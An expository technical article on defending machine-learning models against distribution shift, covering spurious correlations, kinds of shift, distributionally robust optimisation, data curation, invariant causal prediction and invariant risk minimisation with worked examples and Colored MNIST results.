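# Invariant learning, distributionally robust optimisation and pretraining data curation as defences against distribution shift

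## Distribution shift and the three defences

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model is trained on and the data it is used on. The standard example is a classifier that has to tell cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a neural network can classify nearly all of its training pictures correctly by separating green scenes from beige ones. It then fails on a clear picture of a cow on a beach. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) presents this as a thought experiment, and *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports a real case from a commercial image-recognition service. The service labelled a cow in a pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included water, beach and seashore, but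 no animal.

The link between a green background and the label "cow" is a spurious correlation, which is a relation between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but need not hold elsewhere. The background predicts the label well in the training photographs, but we call the correlation spurious because we do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past, which is how Arjovsky and colleagues define the term.

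Developers can prepare for distribution shift in three ways before deployment. They can train the model to rely only on relations that hold in every training environment (invariant learning), train it against the worst case in a chosen set of distributions (distributionally robust optimisation, or DRO), or choose the training data so that it covers more of the world (data curation).

### Risk, environments and groups

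An environment, or domain, is a source or setting with its own data distribution, such as one hospital, one camera or one country. Write $X^e$ for the inputs in environment $e$, $Y^e$ for their labels, and $\ell$ for a loss function that scores how wrong a prediction is. The risk of a predictor $f$ in that environment is its expected loss there, $R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X^e), Y^e)]$. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools all the training data and minimises the average loss. If every training environment supplies the same amount of data, that comes to minimising

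$$R^{\text{avg}}(f) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}_{\text{train}}|} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{train}}} R^e(f).$$

Someone worried about distribution shift cares about a different quantity, the risk in the worst environment the model might ever meet:

$$R^{\text{worst}}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} R^e(f).$$

The set $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ contains the training environments and many others from which nobody has data.

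Arjovsky and colleagues imagine photographs from two countries. In the first, 80 per cent of the cows stand on grass, and in the second, 90 per cent do. Suppose camels stand on sand in the same proportions. A classifier that uses only the background is then right 80 per cent of the time in the first country and 90 per cent in the second, an average of 85 per cent. In a third country, where every cow stands on sand and every camel on grass, it is always wrong.

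The small difference between 80 and 90 per cent is a clue that the background is unreliable, but researchers usually lose this clue by shuffling their data before splitting it into training and test sets. MNIST, a widely used set of handwritten digits, mixes digits from different writers so that its training and test sets have a similar blend. This makes the two distributions more alike, but it also removes the information about what stayed stable from writer to writer.

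A group is a subset of the data defined in advance, often by a label and a spurious attribute. The four groups here are cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. Worst-group accuracy is test accuracy on the group where the model does worst. The background classifier gets every cow on sand wrong, so its worst-group accuracy is zero even in the two training countries, which can't be seen from its average accuracy.

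Arjovsky (2021), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, concedes that one very noisy environment can dominate a worst-case measure, so that two predictors with equal scores there look equally good even if one is much worse everywhere else. The obvious alternative is to average over possible future environments, weighted by how likely they are, but people can rarely specify those probabilities.

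### What changes: inputs, labels or the relation between them

A distribution over inputs $x$ and labels $y$ factorises as $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$ or as $p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$. Each classical kind of shift changes one factor in one of these products and leaves the other factor unchanged.

Covariate shift changes the input distribution, $p(x)$, but leaves $p(y \mid x)$ unchanged. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues built a clean example of this from US census records. Their model predicts whether a Californian earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. Young people made up 80 per cent of the training data, and older people made up 80 per cent of the test data. Accuracy fell by 11.2 points, and the decomposition they used attributed none of this drop to a change in how recorded features relate to income.

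Label shift changes how common each label is, $p(y)$, but leaves $p(x \mid y)$ the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a pneumonia detector trained in August, when 0.1 per cent of patients have the disease. In January it flags 5 per cent of patients, because pneumonia is more common but looks the same on an X-ray. Label shift also changes $p(y \mid x)$. If 90 per cent of pneumonia patients and 5 per cent of other patients cough, about 2 in 100 coughing patients have pneumonia when 0.1 per cent of all patients do, and almost half have it when 5 per cent of all patients do.

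The third possibility is that the relation between input and label changes, which is called concept shift or a $Y \mid X$ shift. When Liu and colleagues moved their income model from California to Puerto Rico, accuracy fell by 10.3 points, and they attributed 89 per cent of the fall to concept shift. People with the same recorded education and occupation earn different amounts in the two places.

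This third kind seems to be the most common in tabular data. In at least 80 per cent of the pairs of places or periods where Liu and colleagues saw accuracy fall by more than 8 points, the changed relation accounted for most of the loss. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a later version of the study, covers 172 pairs from eight datasets and again finds this kind the most common. Liu and colleagues suspect that missing columns are the cause. A census record, for example, omits local prices and politics, which differ between places. A photograph usually contains whatever the labeller needed to see, and a cow on a beach is still labelled a cow, so strong changes of this kind should be rarer in images.

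The classification has a gap where training and test inputs do not overlap. If the training set contains no beaches, for example, nobody can compare what a beach scene implied in training with what it implies in use. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of a changed relation between inputs and labels is ill-defined in such cases.

### New domains and new proportions

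A second way to classify shifts is by where the data come from. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with real-world shifts, treats all data as a mixture of domains, $P = \sum_d q_d P_d$. Each domain $d$ has a fixed distribution $P_d$, and only the weights $q_d$ change.

In domain generalisation, none of the training data comes from the test domains. One WILDS task is to spot tumour tissue in microscope images of lymph nodes, with training images from some hospitals and test images from another. An ERM model scored 93.2 per cent on unseen images from the training hospitals and 70.3 per cent on images from the new one. Some of the gap could be because the new hospital's slides are harder to classify. Earlier work on similar images suggests that differences in how laboratories stain the tissue are a cause.

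In subpopulation shift, every test domain also appears in training, but the proportions differ. Since the future proportions are unknown, the usual goal is to do well on the worst subpopulation. The WILDS example is a classifier for toxic online comments. Koh and colleagues test it separately on comments that mention each of eight demographic identities. Average accuracy was 92.2 per cent, but accuracy on the worst group was 56.0 per cent. Such classifiers can learn to associate the mere mention of certain identities with toxicity.

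Real tasks often combine the two kinds of shift. A model that classifies land use in satellite images has to work in future years, which are new domains, and on every continent, including Africa, which has far fewer training images than the Americas.

### New features and changed correlations

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, propose a further distinction, which bears more directly on the choice of defence. They suppose that some features of an input determine its label, such as the shape of the animal, while others, such as the background, do not. Let $z$ be a feature of the second sort, with distribution $p$ in training and $q$ in use. Diversity shift comes from the set $\mathcal{S}$ of values that occur in only one of the two distributions. Correlation shift comes from the set $\mathcal{T}$ of values that occur in both but go with different labels:

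$$D_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{S}} |p(z)-q(z)|\,dz$$

$$D_{\text{cor}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{T}} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_{y} |p(y \mid z)-q(y \mid z)|\,dz$$

Both lie between 0 and 1. The square root keeps values that hardly occur in one of the distributions from counting for much.

For the cow example, sums replace the integrals in the formulas. The training set has equal numbers of cows and camels, with 90 per cent of the cows on grass and 90 per cent of the camels on sand. If every test photograph shows snow, the two sets share no backgrounds, so $D_{\text{div}} = 1$ and $D_{\text{cor}} = 0$. If the test photographs instead show the same grass and sand with the proportions swapped, so that 90 per cent of the cows are on sand and 90 per cent of the camels are on grass, both backgrounds also occur in training. Then $D_{\text{div}} = 0$, and $D_{\text{cor}} = \frac{1}{2}(0.5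 \times 1.6 + 0.5 \times 1.6) = 0.8$.

The camera-trap photographs of Beery and colleagues are a real dataset that mainly shows diversity shift, since the test images show the same species in the same region but come from cameras the model has never seen. A classifier got 19.06 per cent of the images wrong at familiar locations and 41.04 per cent at new ones. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered these figures to 8.14 and 19.56 per cent, but the error rate at new locations was still more than double the rate at familiar ones, which suggests that scenery is only part of the problem. The standard example of correlation shift is Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits printed in red or green, in which colour correlates with the label in training and the correlation reverses at test time.

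A new domain need not bring new features, as the hospital and toxicity examples might suggest. The test environment of Colored MNIST is a new domain, but it contains no new colour. A subpopulation shift can also be a correlation shift. For example, changing the proportions of the four cow and camel groups changes what a grassy background predicts. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) relates the scheme to older terms by describing diversity shift as a generalisation of covariate shift and noting that correlation shift can arise from a hidden variable that influences both the labels and some of the features.

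### Why every defence is an assumption

No training method can protect against every distribution shift. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives the example of a task with two labels in which every label is flipped. The inputs stay the same, so whatever improves performance on one version of the task reduces it on the other.

That example relies on a change in what the labels mean. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves a version without such a change. The inputs lie on a line, with the training inputs at the odd multiples of a tiny step and the test inputs at the even multiples. All the training inputs have the label 0. The test inputs all have the label 1 in one possible world and 0 in another. Both worlds fit the training data perfectly, and both satisfy covariate shift, because no point ever changes its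 label. Any classifier is right about a given test point in exactly one of the two worlds, so its test error rates in the two worlds add up to 1, and in one of them it is wrong at least half the time. Neither more training data nor unlabelled test inputs would help.

In this setting, there is a guarantee if the class of classifiers in use cannot easily tell training inputs from test inputs and some single classifier in that class does well on both. Assuming covariate shift and only one of these conditions is not enough.

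*Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026), a later theoretical paper, finds that a guarantee still needs structural assumptions connecting the region a learner observes to the region where it is tested. Arjovsky calls the subject "unsolvable without assumptions on the task at hand" and says these assumptions must be weak enough to hold in practice but strong enough to bring an improvement.

### What each defence assumes

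Invariant learning assumes that some features have the same relationship to the label in every environment, including unseen ones. It also needs training environments that differ enough to expose the unstable features. If 90 per cent of cows were on grass in both of two training countries, for example, the data would not show that the link between cows and grass can change. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), an invariant learning method, searches for a representation of the input on which one classifier is optimal in all the training environments.

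DRO assumes that the distribution encountered in deployment lies inside an uncertainty set, which the developer specifies beforehand. If that set contains all mixtures of the four cow and camel groups, high error on cows on sand counts against the model during training, however few such examples there are. Distributions that include snowfields lie outside the set, so DRO offers no guarantee of performance on them.

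Data curation assumes that developers can gather examples of the kinds of input the model will receive in use, and that the relationship between inputs and labels will be the same as in training. If so, ordinary ERM may be enough. Arjovsky points out that a cow's shape matches the label every time and the green background only 90 per cent of the time, so minimising the average loss would favour shape, given enough data from a varied enough environment. But models with more parameters than training examples tend to pick up the background anyway.

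There are also problems that no amount of data from the training environments will fix. In another of Arjovsky's examples, a cause $X_1$ produces $Y$, and $Y$ produces an effect $X_2$:

$$X_1 = N_1, \qquad Y = X_1 + N_2, \qquad X_2 = \beta Y + N_3$$

The three $N$ terms are independent noise with variance 1, and $\beta$ depends on the environment. Training data come from $\beta = 10$ and $\beta = 20$. At $\beta = 10$, predicting $Y$ from $X_2$ gives a mean squared error of about 0.01, against 1 for predicting it from $X_1$. ERM will therefore rely on $X_2$. But in an environment where $\beta = -200$, the predictor fitted to $X_2$ at $\beta = 10$ has an error of about 870, while the error from $X_1$ is still 1.

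Minimising the worst risk over the two training environments does not help. Under standard regularity conditions, the solution also minimises, at least locally, some weighted average of the two risks, and every such average favours $X_2$. DRO would need negative values of $\beta$ in its uncertainty set, and curation would need them in the data. An invariant method can avoid relying on $X_2$ because the relation between $X_2$ and $Y$ differs between the two training environments, while the relation between $X_1$ and $Y$ does not. Arjovsky describes this as the difference between interpolation and extrapolation.

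Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning Under Mixed Shifts*, observe that one task can combine a spurious correlation with a shortage of the examples that contradict it. Comparing environments can reveal that the correlation is unstable, but common examples dominate each environment's average, so invariance is not simply the stronger defence. Giving rare examples more weight increases their influence on training but does not make the resulting predictor stable across environments.

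### Adapting to test data

All three defences are applied before any data from the deployment environment is available. Another family of methods adjusts the model once that data is available. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) distinguishes domain adaptation, where the learner has unlabelled examples from the test domain, from domain generalisation, where it has none.

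Lipton and colleagues use the extra data to adapt the pneumonia detector. They measure on the original data how often the detector confuses each label with each other label, count how often it predicts each label on the new data, and solve a system of linear equations for the new label frequencies. For example, if the detector catches 80 per cent of pneumonia cases, never raises a false alarm and flags 5 per cent of patients, then 6.25 per cent have pneumonia. They can then retrain the model with each example weighted to match the new frequencies. The calculation is sound only if the shift is a label shift.

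Adaptation also relies on assumptions, and a wrong one can increase error. Ben-David and colleagues construct two tasks with identical training data and identical unlabelled test inputs. Reweighting the training data to resemble the test inputs lowers the error from 1 to nearly 0 in one task but raises it from nearly 0 to 1 in the other. Labels from the new setting would distinguish the two tasks. When the relation between input and label changes, the original data may reveal little about the new setting. Liu and colleagues found that even a small labelled sample from the new setting helps considerably in such cases.

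## Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) grew out of a method for finding causes. Suppose that low air pressure brings rain and also moves a barometer's needle, so that the pressure and the needle both predict rain. If someone tampers with the barometers, the rule based on pressure still works but the rule based on the needle fails. In general, a prediction from the direct causes of an outcome keeps working when something else in the system changes. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, use this fact in reverse by looking for prediction rules that stay the same across environments and inferring the causes from them.

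### Invariant causal prediction

A structural equation describes how a variable gets its value from other variables and some noise. For example, $Y \leftarrow X_1 + N$ means that $X_1$ is a direct cause of $Y$. Changing $X_1$ changes $Y$, but setting $Y$ by hand leaves $X_1$ unchanged. An intervention replaces one or more of the equations, such as by fixing a variable at a constant or increasing its noise. Each environment results from some set of interventions, and the researcher need not know which ones.

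If no intervention touches the equation for $Y$ itself, and no hidden variable influences both $Y$ and its causes, the relation between $Y$ and its direct causes is the same in every environment. In the linear case (leaving out the constant term),

$$Y^e = X^e \gamma^* + \varepsilon^e,$$

where the weights $\gamma^*$ and the distribution of the noise $\varepsilon^e$ do not depend on $e$, and the noise is independent of the direct causes. The direct causes are the variables with non-zero weights, and $S^*$ stands for the set of them. Indirect causes won't do. If $X_5$ affects $Y$ only by way of $X_2$, an intervention that fixes $X_2$ breaks the link between $X_5$ and $Y$.

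For every subset $S$ of the variables, the method regresses $Y$ on the variables in $S$ and tests whether the coefficients and the variance of the errors are equal in all environments. It then reports the variables that appear in every subset the test did not reject. Let $\alpha$ be the largest chance that the test wrongly rejects an invariant subset. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, the test does not reject the true set $S^*$ of direct causes, so every reported variable belongs to $S^*$.

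This guarantee holds however uninformative the environments are, but the list may be empty. If all the environments are identical, even the empty subset passes the test, so the list is empty. Environments that differ more rule out more subsets, so the list can grow. Peters and colleagues prove that, in linear models with Gaussian noise, the method can identify all the direct causes if each variable other than $Y$ is fixed, in an experiment of its own, at a value different from its usual mean. In some causal structures, one experiment on the right variable is enough.

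Peters and colleagues tested the method on yeast, using the activity of 6,170 genes. One environment was 160 ordinary samples, and the other was 1,479 strains that each had one gene deleted. To check a predicted cause, they used a strain that lacked that gene and had been kept out of the analysis. They counted the prediction as right if the target gene's activity in that strain was in the top or bottom 1 per cent of its ordinary range. Six of the eight predictions they could check were right, whereas random guesses would be right 9.2 per cent of the time. Four rival methods each got one or two of their top eight right. The result depended somewhat on the settings, and when Peters and colleagues accepted models that fitted less well, 9 of 21 predictions were right.

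With $d$ variables there are $2^d$ subsets to test, so for the yeast data Peters and colleagues had to pick ten candidate causes for each gene beforehand and try subsets of at most three. Arjovsky objects to the amount of computation this takes. He also points out that if the data fit the causal model only approximately, the tests can reject every subset and leave the user with no predictor. His main objection is that in images no fixed subset of pixels has a stable relation to the label, because the cow is in different pixels in different photographs. A method for images therefore has to learn features that do have a stable relation to the label.

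### A worked example

Arjovsky and colleagues explain their alternative with a model of three variables. Write $s$ for a variance that differs between environments:

$$X_1 \leftarrow \mathcal{N}(0, s), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + \mathcal{N}(0, s), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + \mathcal{N}(0, 1).$$

The task is to predict $Y$ from $X_1$, its cause, and $X_2$, its effect. There are two training environments, $s = 10$ and $s = 20$. After training, the model may be used in any environment produced by replacing the equations for $X_1$ and $X_2$, or by changing the noise in $Y$ within some finite range.

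As an estimate of $Y$, $X_1$ has an error with variance $s$ and $X_2$ has an error with variance 1. The two errors are independent, so the best linear combination weights each estimate in inverse proportion to its error variance:

$$\hat{Y} = \frac{1}{s+1} X_1 + \frac{s}{s+1} X_2.$$

These weights depend on $s$, as does the weight in a regression on $X_2$ alone, which is $2s/(2s+1)$. Only the regression on $X_1$ alone gives the same rule in both environments.

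| Regression on | Weights at $s=10$ | Weights at $s=20$ | Mean squared error at $s=10$ | Mean squared error at $s=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 1 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| $X_2$ | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 | 0.909 | 0.952 |

The stable rule, which uses $X_1$ alone, is also by far the least accurate in training, with an average error of 15. ERM on equal amounts of data from the two environments gives a weight of 1/16 to $X_1$ and 15/16 to $X_2$, for an average error of about 0.94.

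Suppose an intervention cuts the link between $Y$ and $X_2$. If it sets $X_2$ to 0 and $s = 10$, the ERM predictor has an error of 18.8, while the predictor $\hat{Y} = X_1$ still has an error of 10. If it sets $X_2$ to a million, the ERM error is close to $10^{12}$ and the error of $\hat{Y} = X_1$ is still 10. Since $X_2$ can be arbitrarily large, $\hat{Y} = X_1$ is the only linear predictor whose worst-case error is finite.

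Invariant causal prediction also fails here, because it requires the errors to have the same distribution in every environment. The errors of the regression on $X_1$ have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so with enough data the test rejects the correct answer. It also rejects the other three subsets, so the method reports no causes. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore require only that the best prediction be the same function of the features in every environment, and allow the noise around it to vary.

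### The invariant predictor

The general definition splits a predictor into a representation $\Phi$, which turns an input into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. (Arjovsky and colleagues use the word "classifier" for regression too.) The representation elicits an invariant predictor $w \circ \Phi$ across a set of environments $\mathcal{E}$ if one and the same classifier is optimal in all of them:

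$$w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \quad \text{for all } e \in \mathcal{E}.$$

With squared error, or with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the best prediction from a set of features is the conditional mean of $Y$. The definition then says that

$$\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e) = h] = \mathbb{E}[Y^{e'} \mid \Phi(X^{e'}) = h]$$

for any two environments and any feature value $h$ that occurs in both. Take the two countries where 80 and 90 per cent of the cows stand on grass, with as many camels as cows and the camels on sand in the same proportions. A representation that keeps only the background fails the test, because a green picture shows a cow 80 per cent of the time in one country and 90 per cent in the other. A representation that keeps the animal's shape passes.

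Some domain adaptation methods impose a different kind of invariance, requiring the features themselves to have the same distribution in every environment. This would rule out $X_1$ in the worked example, since its variance changes. It would also force errors if half the animals were cows in one country and nine in ten in another. A classifier that labels half the pictures "cow" in the first country would have to do the same in the second, where it would get at least 40 per cent of them wrong.

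Invariance alone isn't enough for a useful predictor. A representation that maps every input to the same value is invariant whenever the average of $Y$ is the same everywhere, but it predicts nothing beyond that average. IRM therefore looks for the most accurate predictor among the invariant ones:

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w}\ \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{such that} \quad R^e(w \circ \Phi) = \min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e,$$

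where $e$ runs over the training environments.

Arjovsky proves a simple bound that shows what such a predictor would be worth. Suppose the loss never exceeds $C$. Suppose also that, for every feature value, the label's distribution differs by at most $\delta_{\text{INV}}$ between any two environments, measured by the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same event. If the expected loss in one training environment is at most $\delta_{\text{ERR}}$ at every feature value, then the expected loss in any environment is at most

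$$\delta_{\text{ERR}} + C\,\delta_{\text{INV}}.$$

For example, if the loss is capped at 1, the training loss is 0.05 and the gap is 0.02, the loss can't exceed 0.07 in any environment. But $\delta_{\text{INV}}$ covers all environments, including those nobody has data from, and training can enforce invariance only across the environments in the training data.

### From the constraint to a penalty

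The IRM objective is hard to optimise because it has two levels. Each constraint contains its own minimisation problem, and changing $\Phi$ changes the solutions to all of these problems. Arjovsky and colleagues derive a practical version, IRMv1, in several steps.

They begin by replacing the constraints with a penalty. Let $\mathbb{D}(w, \Phi, e)$ measure how far $w$ is from being optimal in environment $e$, and let $\lambda$ set how much this counts against accuracy. The sum again runs over the training environments:

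$$L(\Phi, w) = \sum_{e} \left[ R^e(w \circ \Phi) + \lambda\, \mathbb{D}(w, \Phi, e) \right].$$

For a linear classifier with squared error, least squares gives the optimal classifier in each environment directly:

$$w_\Phi^e = \mathbb{E}\left[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top\right]^{-1} \mathbb{E}\left[\Phi(X^e) Y^e\right].$$

An obvious choice of penalty is the squared distance between the two classifiers, $\|w - w_\Phi^e\|^2$. The worked example shows why it is a bad one. Let the representation be $\Phi(x) = (x_1, c\,x_2)$, so that $c$ controls how much of $X_2$ gets through, and let the classifier be $w = (1, 0)$, which ignores the second feature. The right value of $c$ is 0. For any other value, least squares undoes the scaling by dividing the weight on the second feature by $c$, and the distance penalty is

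$$\left(\frac{s}{s+1}\right)^2 \left(1 + \frac{1}{c^2}\right).$$

At $s = 10$, this is 1.7 for $c = 1$, 83 for $c = 0.1$ and more than 8,000 for $c = 0.01$. At $c = 0$ exactly, it drops to zero. An optimiser that follows the slope of this penalty moves away from the right answer, towards larger values of $c$. (Arjovsky and colleagues write that the penalty approaches zero as $c$ grows. In this example the limit is 0.83, but the slope still points the wrong way.)

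The trouble comes from the matrix inverse, so they multiply it away. The optimal classifier satisfies $\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]\,w = \mathbb{E}[\Phi Y]$, and the new penalty measures how badly $w$ violates this equation:

$$\mathbb{D}_{\text{lin}}(w, \Phi, e) = \left\| \mathbb{E}\left[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top\right] w - \mathbb{E}\left[\Phi(X^e) Y^e\right] \right\|^2.$$

In the example, this equals $c^2 s^2$. At $s = 10$ it is 100 for $c = 1$, 1 for $c = 0.1$ and 0.01 for $c = 0.01$, so it falls smoothly to zero at the right answer, $c = 0$.

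An optimiser can shrink this penalty without making the predictor any more invariant. Halving all the features and doubling all the weights leaves every prediction unchanged but cuts $\mathbb{D}_{\text{lin}}$ to a quarter, and repeating this can make the penalty arbitrarily small. Fixing $w$ in advance and training only $\Phi$ prevents such rescaling. In principle, the restriction loses no generality, because the representation can absorb any invertible change to the classifier.

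The fixed classifier can even be the single number 1. For a linear predictor with weight vector $v$ and convex losses, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that $v$ splits into a representation and a classifier that is optimal in every environment if and only if

$$v^\top \nabla R^e(v) = 0 \quad \text{for all } e.$$

The left-hand side is the slope of the risk when we multiply the whole predictor by a number $w$ and vary $w$ around 1. So it is enough to multiply all the model's outputs by a common factor and check whether a factor other than 1 would reduce the loss in any environment. For squared error, the square of this slope is $\mathbb{D}_{\text{lin}}$ up to a constant. The slope also makes sense for other losses and for neural networks, which gives the final form:

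$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{train}}} R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w = 1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2. \qquad \text{(IRMv1)}$$

Here $\Phi$ is the entire predictor, and $w$ is a dummy that exists only so that we can take the derivative.

### The penalty at work

Consider a predictor $aX_1 + bX_2$ in the worked example. The slope of its risk at $w = 1$ is

$$2\left[s\left(a^2 + 2ab + 2b^2 - a - 2b\right) + b^2\right].$$

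For the ERM predictor, with $a = 1/16$ and $b = 15/16$, the slope is $+0.59$ at $s = 10$ and $-0.59$ at $s = 20$. Smaller outputs would therefore reduce the error at $s = 10$, and larger outputs would reduce it at $s = 20$. The two slopes cancel in the pooled loss, so ERM leaves the predictor unchanged. IRMv1 squares each slope before adding them, so they don't cancel and the penalty is positive.

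The slope can be zero at both $s = 10$ and $s = 20$ only if $b = 0$ and $a^2 = a$. That leaves two predictors, $\hat{Y} = X_1$ and $\hat{Y} = 0$. Their errors, summed over the two environments, are 30 and 60, so minimising the loss term gives $\hat{Y} = X_1$.

This is the solution in the limit of large $\lambda$, and the minimiser of the IRMv1 objective approaches it slowly. It still gives $X_2$ a weight of about 0.24 at $\lambda = 1{,}000$ and about 0.03 at $\lambda = 1{,}000{,}000$, because a small weight $b$ on $X_2$ reduces the training error in proportion to $b$, while the smallest possible penalty grows only as $b^4$. The sample code that Arjovsky and colleagues publish for a version of this problem multiplies the error by 0.00001 but not the penalty, which corresponds to $\lambda = 100{,}000$.

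Neural networks train on small random batches, so the slope in the penalty is noisy, and squaring it adds the variance of the noise to the result. Arjovsky and colleagues avoid this by computing the slope on two separate batches from the same environment and multiplying the two values. The penalty is also not convex, even for linear predictors. With squared error, the predictors that have zero penalty in one environment form an ellipsoid through the origin, and the invariant predictors lie where the ellipsoids of all the environments intersect. The intersection can consist of several separate pieces, one of which contains the useless predictor $v = 0$, so the result of training can depend on where it starts.

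### How many environments are enough

Two environments were enough in the worked example because they imposed two conditions on two unknown weights. With ten inputs and two environments, the predictors that satisfy both conditions generally form a surface with at least eight dimensions. Training then selects the one with the lowest loss, which may rely on unstable inputs. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore ask how many training environments are needed before invariance across them implies invariance across all environments.

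The answer is for linear models. The label depends on hidden stable variables $H^e$ through $Y^e = H^e \cdot \gamma + \varepsilon^e$, where the noise $\varepsilon^e$ has mean zero and is independent of $H^e$. There are also unstable variables $Z^e$, also hidden, which may be correlated with $H^e$ and with the noise in any way. The model's input $X^e$ is a $d$-dimensional linear mixture of $H^e$ and $Z^e$, from which some linear map can recover $H^e$. The representation $\Phi$ is a matrix of rank $r$, so it keeps $r$ dimensions of the input and discards $d - r$.

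The theorem requires more than

$$d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

training environments, and these must differ enough from one another. The exact condition is that, for every non-zero vector $x$,

$$\dim \operatorname{span}\left\{ \mathbb{E}\left[X^e X^{e\top}\right] x - \mathbb{E}\left[X^e \varepsilon^e\right] \right\}_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{train}}} > d - r.$$

Under these assumptions, if a representation of rank $r$ elicits an invariant predictor across the training environments, it elicits the same predictor across all environments.

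The proof is by counting dimensions. Let $v$ be the weights of the learned predictor on the input and $v^*$ the weights of the correct one, which uses only $H$. If the classifier is optimal in environment $e$, then $\Phi$ maps the vector $\mathbb{E}[X^e X^{e\top}](v - v^*) - \mathbb{E}[X^e \varepsilon^e]$ to zero. These vectors, one for each environment, therefore all lie in the null space of $\Phi$, which has dimension $d - r$. If $v$ were different from $v^*$, the condition above would make the vectors span more than $d - r$ dimensions, so $v$ must equal $v^*$.

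The theorem requires fewer environments when the representation keeps more of the input. With ten input dimensions, a representation that keeps five of them needs eight environments, and one that keeps only one needs 20. The theorem's condition is sufficient, but it often overstates the number needed. In the worked example, where $d = 2$ and $r = 1$, it gives four environments, although two are enough.

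The diversity condition is mild in the sense that it fails with probability zero if we pick the covariances of the inputs at random. But the environments must have different distributions, so two random halves of one dataset count as one environment. Splitting the data by a recorded variable can produce different distributions, but splitting by the wrong variable destroys the invariance. If we split the data of the worked example by the size of $X_2$, the relation between $X_1$ and $Y$ is no longer the same in the two parts. Peters and colleagues show that splitting on a variable that $Y$ does not influence is safe. They predicted which of 4,739 American pupils would get a university degree, using those who lived near a four-year college as one environment and those who lived further away as the other.

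The theory is much weaker for neural networks. Arjovsky gives a similar count for nonlinear models: a model with $q$ parameters and $p$-dimensional features needs roughly $q/p$ environments. A network with a million parameters and 100 features would therefore need about 10,000. Environments usually satisfy the diversity condition in the linear case, but he could not show this for the nonlinear case, so he calls the result mostly illustrative.

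He needs far fewer environments, only two, when he assumes more about the problem. He assumes that the label is binary, with a hidden discrete cause $H$ and a hidden binary effect $Z$, and that the input is an invertible function of $H$ and $Z$. Noise flips the label with the same probability in every environment, and $Z$ is a copy of the label, flipped with a probability that depends on the environment. For almost every pair of these environment-dependent probabilities, any representation that gives the label the same conditional distribution in both environments must discard $Z$, however flexible the network that computes it. The theorem requires the conditional distributions to match exactly, which is a stronger condition than a zero slope in IRMv1.

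### The original experiments

Arjovsky and colleagues first tested IRMv1 on an enlarged version of the worked example, with ten-dimensional $X_1$ and $X_2$ and three training environments. They made eight variants. In some, a hidden variable influenced $X_1$, $Y$ and $X_2$, and in some the model received only a scrambled mixture of the inputs. IRMv1 recovered the correct weights more accurately than ERM and invariant causal prediction in all eight, and in most cases its errors were orders of magnitude smaller than those of ERM. Invariant causal prediction rejected most inputs as causes, as its guarantee would suggest, so it gave little weight to the effects of $Y$ but also missed many of the real causes.

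The better-known experiment is Colored MNIST, which has the structure of the two-environment theorem. The task is to tell the digits 0 to 4 (label 0) from the digits 5 to 9 (label 1). Arjovsky and colleagues flip each label with probability 0.25, so a classifier that identified every digit correctly would match the label only 75 per cent of the time. They then colour each image red if the resulting label is 1 and green if it is 0, and swap the colour with probability 0.2 in one training environment, 0.1 in the other and 0.9 in the test environment.

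In training, colour predicts the label better than the digit does. It predicts the label correctly 80 per cent of the time in one training environment and 90 per cent in the other, but only 10 per cent of the time in the test environment. If the two labels are equally common, a red 7 has label 1 with probability 0.92 in the first training environment, 0.96 in the second and 0.25 in the test environment. Given only that the digit is a 7, the probability is 0.75 in all three.

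The label noise is essential to the design because, without it, minimising the average loss would tend to favour the digit over the colour, just as it would favour a cow's shape over the background.

Arjovsky and colleagues trained small neural networks on the two training environments, ten times for each method. For comparison, they also trained an ERM model on greyscale versions of the images, so it could not use colour.

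| Method | Accuracy in training environments (%) | Accuracy in test environment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 ± 0.2 | 17.1 ± 0.6 |
| IRMv1 | 70.8 ± 0.9 | 66.9 ± 2.5 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 ± 0.2 | 73.0 ± 0.4 |
| Best possible invariant model | 75 | 75 |
| Random guessing | 50 | 50 |

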